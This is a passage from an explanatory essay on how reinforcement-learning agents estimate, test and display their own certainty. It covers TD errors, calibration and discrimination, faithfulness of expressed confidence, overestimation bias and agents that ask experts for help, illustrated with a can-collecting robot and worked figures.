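# How learning agents use and express their own certainty

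## What a learning agent can be certain about, and how certainty is tested

A learning agent is a program, sometimes one that controls a robot, whose behaviour changes with experience. As it learns, it computes numbers such as estimates of how well things will go from here, the sizes of its past mistakes, and the spread among several estimates of the same thing. Engineers often treat one of these numbers as a measure of how certain the agent is. They use it to determine whether the agent goes ahead, asks a person or declines, and they may also show it to people nearby as a percentage, a hedged sentence or a slower movement of the robot's arm. These uses don't guarantee that the number reflects what the agent has learned, or that people are shown it accurately. Explaining how to check either requires some terms from reinforcement learning and statistics.

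### A robot that collects cans

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. At every step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. In the simplest version, the state is the battery charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, go back to base and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, and a reward of −3 if the battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue it.

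The next can is not all that counts, because searching drains the battery. The agent therefore aims at the return, the discounted sum of the rewards it receives from some moment on:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return, or discounted total, of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The agent cannot see the return in advance, so it learns a value estimate, which is its prediction of the return that follows from a state or an action.

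One way to improve a value estimate is to wait until the run is over, add up the rewards and correct the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* from the same textbook treats as the central new idea of the field, makes a correction after every step instead. It uses the TD error, the gap between the old value estimate and the reward received plus the discounted value estimate of what comes next:

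δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose the robot's state also includes the corridor it is in. In a corridor with a value estimate of 4, it finds a can (reward 1) and then moves to a corridor with a value estimate of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The agent adds only a fraction of this error, set by the step size, to its estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the first corridor rises from 4 to 4.15. If the same thing happened on every visit and the second corridor's estimate stayed at 5, the error would shrink by a tenth each time, to about 0.18 after twenty visits.

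A small TD error shows only that two neighbouring estimates agree, and both may be wrong, since the 5 in the calculation is itself an estimate. Many systems nevertheless treat a shrinking error roughly as growing certainty. The textbook's example of a drive home illustrates the problem, with minutes in place of rewards and no discounting. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, he expects another 10. Ten minutes after that, he turns into his own street and expects 3, which proves right. The TD errors are 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, then 10 + 3 − 10 = 3, then 0. They add up to 8, the amount by which the first forecast missed, since the rest of the drive took 23 minutes. In general, as long as the estimates do not change along the way, the gap between a value estimate and the actual return is the discounted sum of all the TD errors that follow,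 so a single error can be small even when the forecast is badly off.

The TD error is also available only after the agent acts, because it depends on the next reward and the next state. Before acting, the agent has to rely on a record of past errors or learn to predict future ones. In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) proposed predicting the errors, as well as how often the agent visits a state and how much its predictions vary. These signals can conflict for the same corridor.

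A value estimate does not measure certainty, because an estimate of 5.5 looks the same after one visit as after a thousand. Certainty about a value also differs from certainty about a choice. An agent with only rough estimates of two actions, one around 4 and the other around 9, can still be nearly sure which is better, while an agent with precise estimates of 5.00 and 5.01 can have little idea. Psychologists make the same distinction in people. In *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* (Boldt, Blundell and De Martino, 2019), volunteers chose repeatedly between two gambling machines and rated their confidence in each machine's average payout and in their choice. When confidence in the payouts was low, they explored more, more often choosing the machine they had rated lower. Confidence in the payouts also influenced confidence in the choice.

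### Ignorance and chance

If the corridor instead yields two cans on half of the visits and none on the other half, the average reward is still 1 and the value estimate still settles around 5.5, but the TD error keeps swinging between roughly +1 and −1 however long the robot trains. An engineer who used the size of recent errors to measure uncertainty would conclude that the robot does not yet know this corridor, even though it has fully learned the corridor's average.

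Statisticians distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little experience, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much the agent learns. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

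Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that when an agent has to act at once, it may not matter whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. The difference matters when the agent has other options, because asking a person or collecting more data can reduce ignorance but is wasted effort against chance. Declining to act may still be wise when the outcome depends on chance, if a bad outcome would be serious.

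The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction has a clear meaning only relative to a particular model of the situation. For example, if the can robot's gauge shows only "high" and "low", a battery that dies in the middle of a search looks like bad luck. With a finer gauge, the robot could predict many of these failures.

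*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. It gives the example of a learner that has narrowed its beliefs about a yes-or-no event to two hypotheses, that the event always happens or that it never does. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many remain. The paper also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which many types of methods produced separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The distinction can still be useful, but calling a signal "epistemic" proves little. Better evidence would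 be that the signal falls as the agent gains experience of a situation and does not stay high when the only remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

### The signal, the rule and the display

People ordinarily use "certainty" for several parts of a machine at once. Suppose the can robot keeps a running average of the size of its TD errors in each corridor. That average is its certainty signal, an internal quantity that somebody reads as a measure of how sure the agent is. Under a threshold rule, the robot searches on its own when the average is below 0.5, and otherwise messages the caretaker and waits. The display, the part that a person sees, is a lamp on the robot's back that glows green or amber depending on the average.

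An engineer can change any of these without changing the others. If she moves the threshold from 0.5 to 2, the robot asks for help less often even though it has learned nothing. If she rewires the lamp, people form a new impression of the robot, although it behaves as before. A robot that asks too rarely may therefore have a poor signal, or a good signal with a badly placed threshold, and an observer can't tell which just by watching it.

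*Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes part of this separation. It distinguishes a robot's own uncertainty, its ability to express that uncertainty, and a person's ability to understand what it expresses. The last is easy to forget, but a visitor may mistake an amber lamp meant to show uncertainty for a battery light. The paper also says that a robot's uncertainty can be measured directly because it is just the accuracy of its predictions, which seems to be a mistake. Accuracy depends on how the predictions turn out, while the signal is a number inside the machine before then, so a test has to check whether the two agree.

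### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities an agent states and how often its predictions are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. More generally, for every p from 0 to 1, predictions made with confidence p should be correct with probability p.

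A robot that uses a threshold to decide when to act needs accurate probabilities. Suppose that a search on a low battery ends either with one can, for a reward of 1, or with a rescue, for a reward of −3, and that waiting earns 0. Considering only that one step, a search with a probability p of success has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The robot should therefore search when p is above 0.75 and wait when it is below, provided that p matches how often such searches succeed. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to searches that succeed 60% of the time, it will search and lose 0.6 per search on average.

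No finite test can check every possible value of p. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights according to how many predictions each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number of predictions, and a perfect score is 0. If an agent makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

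A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one on the same photographs. The newer network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. They found that rescaling confidence with a single number, fitted on separate data, corrected most such gaps. Developers can also train for calibration using scoring rules, formulas under which a model scores best on average by giving the true probability.

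This test often doesn't apply to raw signals from reinforcement learning. An average TD error of 0.5 is in units of reward, so it makes no sense to ask whether it comes true half of the time. To test it, someone first has to convert it into a probability, such as the probability that the return will fall within 1 of the value estimate.

### Discrimination

An agent that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding when to ask for help, because it never changes. Calibration is measured over groups of predictions, so it can miss large differences within a group. Suppose the can robot gives every search an 80% chance of success, but succeeds on all of its searches in one wing of the building and 60% in the other. If it searches equally often in both, it is perfectly calibrated overall. Hüllermeier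 and Waegeman make the same point using a patient who wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, not on average.

The constant 70% lacks discrimination, which is how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1, while guessing and the constant 70% both give 0.5.

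AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all five changes their calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.67. AUROC can therefore be computed from an average TD error without rescaling it, provided someone has decided what counts as a right prediction. For the same reason, rescaling that preserves the order cannot help an agent tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

How much discrimination an agent needs depends on what its designers want from the threshold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a well-calibrated language model that answers factual questions, gets a quarter of them wrong, and has an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range the paper found in published results. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.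 At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. A well-calibrated model can therefore still lose many correct answers by abstaining. The exact percentages depend on the simulation, but the general point should apply to any agent with a threshold rule.

### Faithfulness

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with what happened. Faithfulness is the agreement between the certainty an agent expresses and its internal certainty signal, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This form of the idea comes from work on language models. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) splits a response into separate assertions and checks whether each one is worded as decisively as the model's inner confidence warrants. "Barack Obama is an American politician" is a flat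 assertion, while "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is hedged. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the faithfulness score as one minus the average gap between decisiveness and inner confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the flat assertion has a value of 1 for both, and the hedged one has decisiveness 0.4 and inner confidence 0.9, the gaps are 0 and 0.5. The score is then 0.75.

A plain average of this sort can overstate how well a model's wording reflects its confidence. A model that is nearly always confident internally and never hedges will score close to 1, even if its wording never responds to its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore uses a version that takes the level of internal confidence into account, with an expected score of 0.5 when wording and confidence are unrelated. Any such score also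 depends on which internal signal the researcher chooses. Yona and colleagues count a model as confident in an answer if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. That is a reasonable choice, but a model can also repeat the same mistake consistently.

A display can faithfully report a robot's inner estimate and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the can robot estimates a 90% probability that its battery will last through a search, and its screen shows 90%, but the battery lasts in only six of every ten searches. The screen correctly reports an estimate that is too high. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will fix them. Changing the screen to show 60% would give people a better estimate but would not improve the robot's own decisions.

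The reverse case is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer finds from last month's logs that searches succeed 80% of the time in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, and programs the screen to show those figures according to the time of day. The figures are well calibrated and discriminate to some extent, but they have no connection to what the robot has learned. If the robot learns one morning that a corridor has turned dangerous, its inner signal changes but the screen still shows 80%. The caretaker sees that figure even as the threshold rule, which uses the signal, makes the robot stop and ask. The figure may be good enough for forecasting success, but it is unsuitable for predicting what the robot will do next or judging where it needs more teaching.

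When an agent is said to "know how sure it is", there are four things to find out: which quantity is measured, what it changes in the agent's behaviour, who sees it and in what form, and whether anyone checked it against outcomes.

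## A simulated robot that predicts its own errors

Sherstan and colleagues proposed in a position paper that an agent should predict its own errors, and illustrated the idea with a simulated robot in a small grid. They did not test it with users or check whether a robot with these predictions earns more reward than one without. The example is still useful because it combines several possible certainty signals in one robot and these signals conflict.

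### Predicting signals other than reward

A general value function (GVF) works like a value estimate, but it can predict any signal the agent observes, not only reward. For example, it might predict a battery reading or the position of a joint. A designer defines a GVF by choosing the signal to predict (the cumulant), the way of behaving that the prediction assumes, and the discount, which sets how far ahead the prediction reaches. The discount can differ from state to state, and a state with a discount of 0 ends the prediction.

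Suppose the can-collecting robot must predict how much charge it would use driving back to base. The cumulant is the charge lost at each step, the assumed behaviour is driving to base, and the discount is 1 everywhere except at the base, where it is 0. In one corridor the robot predicts a loss of 12 units. It loses 2 on the way to the next corridor and predicts a further loss of 11 from there. The TD error is 2 + 11 − 12 = 1, so the robot raises its first estimate by a fraction of that error. This is the ordinary TD rule with charge in place of reward. The robot's own sensors provide the correct answers, so nobody has to supply them.

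Researchers had already used such predictions to trigger reflexes in mobile robots and to control prosthetic arms. Sherstan and colleagues suggested also taking cumulants from the learning process itself. One GVF might predict the charge used on the way to base, while another predicts the TD errors of the first. Cumulants could also include changes in the agent's learned weights and statistics on how often it visits each state.

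They acknowledge that statisticians have other tools for this, such as confidence intervals and ensembles, which are groups of separate estimates whose spread indicates uncertainty. They prefer GVFs partly because the agent can update one at every step, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of input features. The agent can also include the predicted errors in its description of the current situation, and so learn to behave differently where its predictions tend to fail.

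A GVF can also predict large errors before the robot reaches them. If the expected squared errors on the robot's next three steps are 0, 0 and 25, a GVF with a discount of 0.9 has a value of 0 + 0 + 0.9² × 25, or about 20, before the first step. A running average kept separately for each corridor would stay at 0 until the robot reached the difficult corridor.

### The robot in the grid

The simulated robot moves around a three-by-three grid and learns to predict the colours of the surrounding walls. It represents each colour as a hue, a number from 0 up to 360, and has one GVF for each of the four directions. It sees a wall's hue only when it moves into that wall. The hues can change at every step, but only the upper wall's hue varies a lot. The robot moves at random, but more often up and left, so it gathers most of its experience in the upper left of the grid and little in the lower right.

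Sherstan and colleagues give this robot three measures of confidence in its colour predictions:

- **Visits.** The cumulant is a constant, and the prediction starts at 0. They give no worked numbers, but with a constant of 1, a discount of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the prediction would be 0.1 after one visit, 0.65 after ten and above 0.99 after fifty. A value near 1 therefore indicates plenty of experience.
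- **Expected squared TD error.** The cumulant is the square of the colour prediction's TD error. This prediction starts high and falls wherever the errors turn out to be small.
- **Variance.** This is how widely the signal varies around its own average. The robot can compute it from two predictions, one of the signal and one of the signal's square, because variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average.

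The measures give different results in the upper-left corner. The robot has moved both up and left from there many times, so the visit measure gives high confidence in both predictions. The squared error is low for the left wall but remains high for the upper one, and the variance is similar. Sherstan and colleagues conclude that the robot should trust its leftward prediction and distrust the upward one. In the lower right, confidence is low on every measure because the robot has hardly been there.

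Whether the robot should distrust its upward prediction depends on what the prediction is for. It may be a very accurate estimate of the average colour over many visits, even though it is of little use for predicting which colour the robot will see next.

### One action, several answers

A simpler case makes the difference exact. Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 with equal odds and the episode then ends. The agent estimates the action's value by averaging the rewards so far, and the average settles near 5. As in the corridor that yields two cans or none, the TD errors never shrink. They stay near +5 and −5, and their squares stay near 25. Meanwhile, the estimate keeps getting more precise. Its standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true average, is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of the number of tries:

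standard error = 5 / √n

The standard error is 2.5 after four tries, 1 after 25 and 0.5 after 100. It measures how far the estimate probably is from the true value, while the TD errors show how far the next reward will probably fall from the estimate.

Mixing up these two quantities can mislead agents that seek out surprising situations to learn from them. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) measures surprise as the distance between a model's prediction and what the agent then observes, and acknowledges that noise alone can make this distance large. An agent that pursued only large errors would keep returning to the 0-or-10 action, even though it had little left to learn there.

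Squaring the errors also matters because the signed errors +5 and −5 average to zero. An agent that predicted its signed TD error would therefore expect no error from this action. Signed errors are useful for finding an estimate that is consistently too high or too low. If the agent's estimate were 3, the errors would be −3 and +7, and their average, +2, would be the amount by which the estimate is too low. But the agent learns from those same errors, so their average tends towards zero as it corrects its estimate. The squared errors average 29 at an estimate of 3 (from 9 and 49) and 25 at the correct estimate of 5. Correcting this substantial mistake hardly changes the average because most of the squared error comes from chance.

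The following table compares four actions. Every value estimate starts at 0, and the variance is what an agent would calculate from the rewards it has received.

| Action | Visits | Value estimate | Latest squared TD error | Variance of rewards seen | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0 or 10, tried 100 times | 100 | about 5 | about 25 | about 25 | 0.5 |
| Always pays 5, tried 100 times | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
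| Pays 0 or 10, tried once, paid 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 | cannot be estimated |
| Never tried | 0 | 0 | none | none | cannot be estimated |

The visit count is the same for the first two actions, although only one is predictable. The variance is 0 both for the action that always gives a reward of 5 and for the one the agent has tried only once, because a single reward has no others to differ from. Calculating the standard error requires both the variance and the number of tries, which supports Sherstan and colleagues' advice to use several measures of confidence together.

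Even the standard error is accurate only if the agent averages all its experience equally and the odds stay the same. An agent in a changing world usually gives recent rewards more weight, for example by using a fixed step size. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the 0-or-10 action keeps varying around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, whether after 100 tries or 100,000. If the odds change, a high visit count may mostly reflect experience that no longer applies.

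### Places the agent has never been

An agent makes no errors in a state it never visits, so if its prediction of squared error starts at 0, the prediction stays at 0 and the state looks perfectly certain. Sherstan and colleagues avoid this by starting the error prediction high and the visit measure at 0. The robot's low confidence in unexplored cells therefore comes from the designer's starting values, not from learning.

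The starting value for the predicted squared error is hard to choose. In the 0-or-10 example, a starting value of 25 would make an untried action look the same as one the agent had tried 100 times. A starting value of 100 would make the untried action stand out, but the prediction would fall slowly with experience. With a step size of 0.1, an action whose errors were all zero would still have a predicted squared error of about 12 after twenty tries.

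This method is also less dependable outside a small grid. The robot stores its predictions in a table, where each entry keeps its starting value until the robot visits that cell. Larger systems usually compute predictions with a neural network, which uses the same weights for all states. Training on familiar states can then lower the predicted error for unfamiliar ones too, so the warning may disappear before the agent reaches them.

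*Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) therefore treats surprise and novelty as separate signals. Surprise is the mismatch between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed, so it requires a prediction. Novelty applies to situations the agent has never experienced and has no basis to predict. In the grid, the changing upper wall keeps producing surprise long after it has stopped being new, while an unvisited cell is novel but has produced no surprise.

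Visit counts also have a weakness, because each count covers only one state. A robot may have passed through a corridor a thousand times but entered the room beyond it only twice. If it bases the corridor's value on its estimate for the room, the corridor's value estimate is only as reliable as the room's, despite the high count.

### The gap between two values

The gap between an agent's two highest action values can be largest when the agent knows least, though people often treat a large gap as a sign that the agent is sure of its choice. Suppose an agent has two actions that each give a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. After it has tried each once, there is a 50% chance that one gave 10 and the other gave 0. The gap is then 10, the largest possible, although the two actions are equally good. After 100 tries each, the gap will typically be less than 1.

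The gap is better suited to measuring how much depends on the choice. Sequeira and Gervasio describe earlier systems that used it to pick out important moments for people to watch. If the values are accurate, the wider the gap, the worse the consequences of a wrong choice. To read the gap as certainty, a designer would also need to know how precise each value is. A gap of 2 is strong evidence that the higher-valued action is better if the standard error of the difference is 0.2, but very weak evidence if it is 5.

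### How evenly the agent spreads its actions

A designer can also ignore the values and look at what the agent does. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call this measure execution certainty. If an agent nearly always takes the same action in a state, they count the state as certain, and if it spreads its choices over many actions, they count it as uncertain. They suggest that uncertain states are places where the agent could ask a person for help or needs more training. To measure the spread, they use evenness:

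evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of available actions. Actions the agent never took add nothing to the sum. With four actions, evenness is 1 if the agent uses all of them equally, 0.5 if it splits its choices equally between two, and 0 if it always takes the same one. If it takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, evenness is about 0.12.

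Sequeira and Gervasio tried the measure on agents that play Frogger, a video game in which the player moves frogs across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. They counted actions over 2,000 training games and 2,000 later test games, including actions the agents chose during training in order to explore. Suppose an agent visited a state 100 times in training, dividing its moves equally among the four directions, and then 100 times in testing, always moving north. Evenness would be 0.77, even though the trained agent always goes north. Sequeira and Gervasio kept the training data deliberately, to capture situations that were hard to learn, and they point out that one could use the final policy instead. That would show where the agent varies its actions now, rather than where it once did.

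Neither version measures how much the agent knows. An agent that has thoroughly learned that two routes are equally good may alternate between them, and evenness would make it look unsure. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) reports a similar problem with a measure that uses an observed action's probability to score how surprising it is. When two actions are tied for best, each has a probability of at most about a half, so whichever one the agent takes scores as fairly surprising.

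The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will pick an action worth 5.01 over one worth 5.00, so its evenness is 0 however rough its value estimates are. Evenness is also 0 in any state the agent has visited only once, because it took only one action there.

One of the Frogger agents behaved consistently but learned poorly. Sequeira and Gervasio gave it a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting a frog across, and started its values at 0, so it had little reason to explore. In 2,000 test games, it never fell into the river and never finished the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves. Its behaviour was so limited that none of the measures found usefully different moments to show people. Sequeira and Gervasio note that their method cannot find uncertain states when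 an agent's behaviour is highly predictable.

They also tested what 77 participants learned from clips chosen with these measures. Another of their agents could see cars from far away, which made it very cautious on the road. Participants who saw only its certain moments badly misjudged where it spent its time, scoring 0.70 on a scale from 0 (full agreement with the facts) to 1 (no agreement). Those who saw only its uncertain moments scored 0.04. For the best-playing agent, participants judged where it needed practice more accurately from clips of certain moments (0.02) than from clips of uncertain ones (0.29). Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that no single measure gave people a correct understanding of every agent in every situation.

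### Why the best value is usually too high

Some systems use expected reward itself as confidence. Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, built an agent that can follow either its own learned values or a model trained on demonstrations. It keeps a "confidence" for each of these sources in each state and, in the simplest version, follows the higher one. After each action it updates the confidence of the source it followed:

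C(now) ← (1 − F) C(now) + F [R + γC(next)]

This is the TD rule for a value estimate, with F as the step size. For the demonstrations, one version makes F larger when the trained model more strongly favours a single action, but that changes only how quickly the number moves. When Wang and Taylor supplied random demonstrations, the agent learned, as intended, to ignore them almost completely and performed about as well as without them. But the number measures expected reward, so a source that reliably leads to a small reward gets lower "confidence" than a risky one with a high average reward.

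Any display built on expected reward also tends to show too high a value if it shows the agent's estimate for the best action. This is called maximisation bias, and it happens because picking the highest of several uncertain estimates favours those that happen to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent estimates each at +1 or −1 with equal odds. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and −1 in the other, so the display would show 0.5 on average. With four such actions, it would show 0.875 on average.

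Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, can spread the bias to earlier states. The agent corrects each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so an overestimate of that value also raises the estimate for the earlier state. TD errors may not reveal the problem, since they compare one inflated estimate with another.

*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) gives an example using roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. Q-learning reaches the correct values eventually, but after 100,000 updates of every action, with a step size of one divided by the number of updates, it valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. These estimates were more than $22 too high, yet the standard error calculated from the payouts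 of a single-number bet would be only about 2 cents, because the formula accounts for chance in the payouts but not for the bias that learning adds.

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates and use each experience to update only one of them. To update the first set, the agent uses it to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from the second set. To update the second set, it swaps their roles. In the example with two worthless actions, the second set's error doesn't depend on the first set's choice, so the expected value is correctly 0. The method can also underestimate. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the first set picks the wrong one a quarter of the time, the second set's estimate of the best value averages 0.75 instead of 1.

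In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that estimation errors of any origin can produce the bias, even without chance in the environment. They consider a state in which all m actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates add up to zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For two actions with errors of +1 and −1, this minimum is 1.

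Van Hasselt and colleagues then examined DQN, a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen, by comparing its value estimates with the returns it achieved. The estimates were consistently too high, by a huge amount in some games, and scores fell as the overestimation began. Some agents deliberately add a bonus to the values of poorly known actions to encourage exploration. The bias they found instead appears after the agent has updated its estimates, so they call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty."

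Their modified version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second set of estimates. This reduced the problem, but the copy still shares many of the original's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method trains two sets of estimates and reduced the overestimation in 42 of the games. When they gave each set its own network instead of having the two share layers, the estimates often became too low and average performance was somewhat worse.

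Better play and accurate values are therefore separate goals. If every action value is 10 too high, the agent still picks the same action, so an engineer who looks only at game scores has no reason to fix the error. But a person who relies on the displayed value would expect a return 10 too high every time. Nagarajan and colleagues subtracted the return the agent achieved from the value it predicted, and the same test is a sensible check for a display.

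### What to do with low confidence

Designers still have to decide what an agent should do when a certainty signal is low. Other projects use the variance of the return to make an agent ask for help, or turn the TD error into a simulated emotion. Sherstan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on where the agent is. In a safe environment, low confidence can be an opportunity to learn, so the agent might explore. In a dangerous one, it may be a reason to proceed carefully or not at all. They add that an agent could pursue confidence as a goal, by seeking either predictable situations or new ones.

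The choice of measure affects this decision. In the grid, more visits would improve the robot's predictions in the lower right but barely improve them at the upper wall, which keeps changing. A robot that estimated only its expected squared error could not distinguish these cases.

None of the three measures indicates whether a place is dangerous. A designer could add another GVF that predicts damage, but in a place the robot has never visited, that prediction would be as untested as the others. Someone has to tell the robot which unfamiliar places are safe to explore, or give it a cautious starting value for damage.

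## Agents that ask for help when they are uncertain

An agent that is unsure what to do can ask an expert, either a person or a program that already does the task well. Experts have limited time, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. It might ask when several estimates of the same value disagree, when the return varies widely, or when several plans remain plausible. Even with the same experience, an agent will ask in different places depending on which of these signals it uses.

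### Disagreement among several estimates

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) introduces Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), a method for agents that can get advice while they learn. RCMP starts from an ordinary value-based learner, such as the Atari-playing network DQN, and changes only the last layer. The new layer has several sets of outputs, called heads, and each head makes its own estimate of the value of every action.

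The heads share the earlier layers of the network, but they start from different random weights and can learn from different random parts of the agent's experience. They tend to disagree at first and to converge as experience accumulates. RCMP measures the agent's uncertainty by the variance across heads, averaged over the actions:

u(s) = (1/N) Σ var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a)]

Here Q₁(s, a) is the first head's value estimate for action a in state s, h is the number of heads, and the sum runs over the N actions. If u(s) is high and the expert is available, the agent takes the action the expert suggests. Otherwise it acts and explores as usual, based on the average of the heads. In both cases it learns from the resulting rewards rather than by imitating the expert, so it can eventually outperform a mediocre expert.

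Averaging over actions can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose five heads agree exactly about three of four actions, but value the fourth at 1, 1, 0, 0 and −0.5. The variance for that action is 0.36, but the average variance over all four actions is 0.09. With the threshold of 0.11 that Da Silva and colleagues used in one experiment, this agent would not ask for help, even though its heads disagree about whether the fourth action is excellent or harmful.

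That experiment took place in a grid with a goal worth 1 and several holes worth −1 each. In any cell next to a hole, the agent had a 25% chance of falling in, no matter what action it took. The expert followed the best possible policy and could give up to 700 steps of advice. Once the agent asked for help, the expert guided it until the episode ended.

Da Silva and colleagues compared RCMP with learning alone, with advice at random times, and with Importance Advising, an earlier rule in which the expert gives advice when its values for the best and worst actions are far apart. Importance Advising only works if the expert has such values and watches the learner at every step. Over 200 repetitions, RCMP did better than random advice and no advice, and tied with Importance Advising. RCMP also used less advice than random advising and Importance Advising, because it stopped asking early in training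 while they used their whole advice budget.

In the video game Pong, the expert was an agent that had learned to win 21 to 0. RCMP collected more reward than all the alternatives and again used less advice. It outperformed learning alone only after about a million of the three million training steps, well after it had made most of its requests, because the agent must learn a whole sequence of moves before it scores more points. The Pong result is less certain than the grid result, since it comes from 20 repetitions and the published curves show only 60% confidence intervals.

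The variance across heads also fell during training, as a measure of ignorance should. With two heads, it sometimes jumped when the agent met new situations, but with 100 it fell smoothly. Da Silva and colleagues used five as a compromise, since every head adds weights to train. But a falling average is only weak evidence that the variance is high in the states where the agent needs help. A stronger test would compare the states where the heads disagree with those where the agent chooses badly.

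Other uncertainty estimators can replace the heads. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network on the same data as the agent. They ran it 100 times on each state, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and used the variance of the results to estimate uncertainty. They also replaced the fixed threshold with one that adapts to recent uncertainty. Across five Atari games, their methods performed well but did not beat the best existing method for reusing past advice. Nuttall (2022) compared three estimators as triggers for advice in a master's thesis and noted that researchers had made few such comparisons, so the popularity of ensembles is not strong evidence that they work best.

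### When the return could go either way

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that trains alone and can call an expert only after deployment. Their method, HULA, has the agent call the expert when the variance of the return from the current state reaches a threshold. They reason that a high variance means the agent could do very well or very badly by itself, so help could make a large difference.

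An agent can learn this variance in much the same way as it learns values. Let G be the return from the current state s, and G′ the return from the next state s′, so that G = R + γG′. The value V(s) is the average of G. Adding and subtracting γV(s′) splits the gap between the return and its average into two parts:

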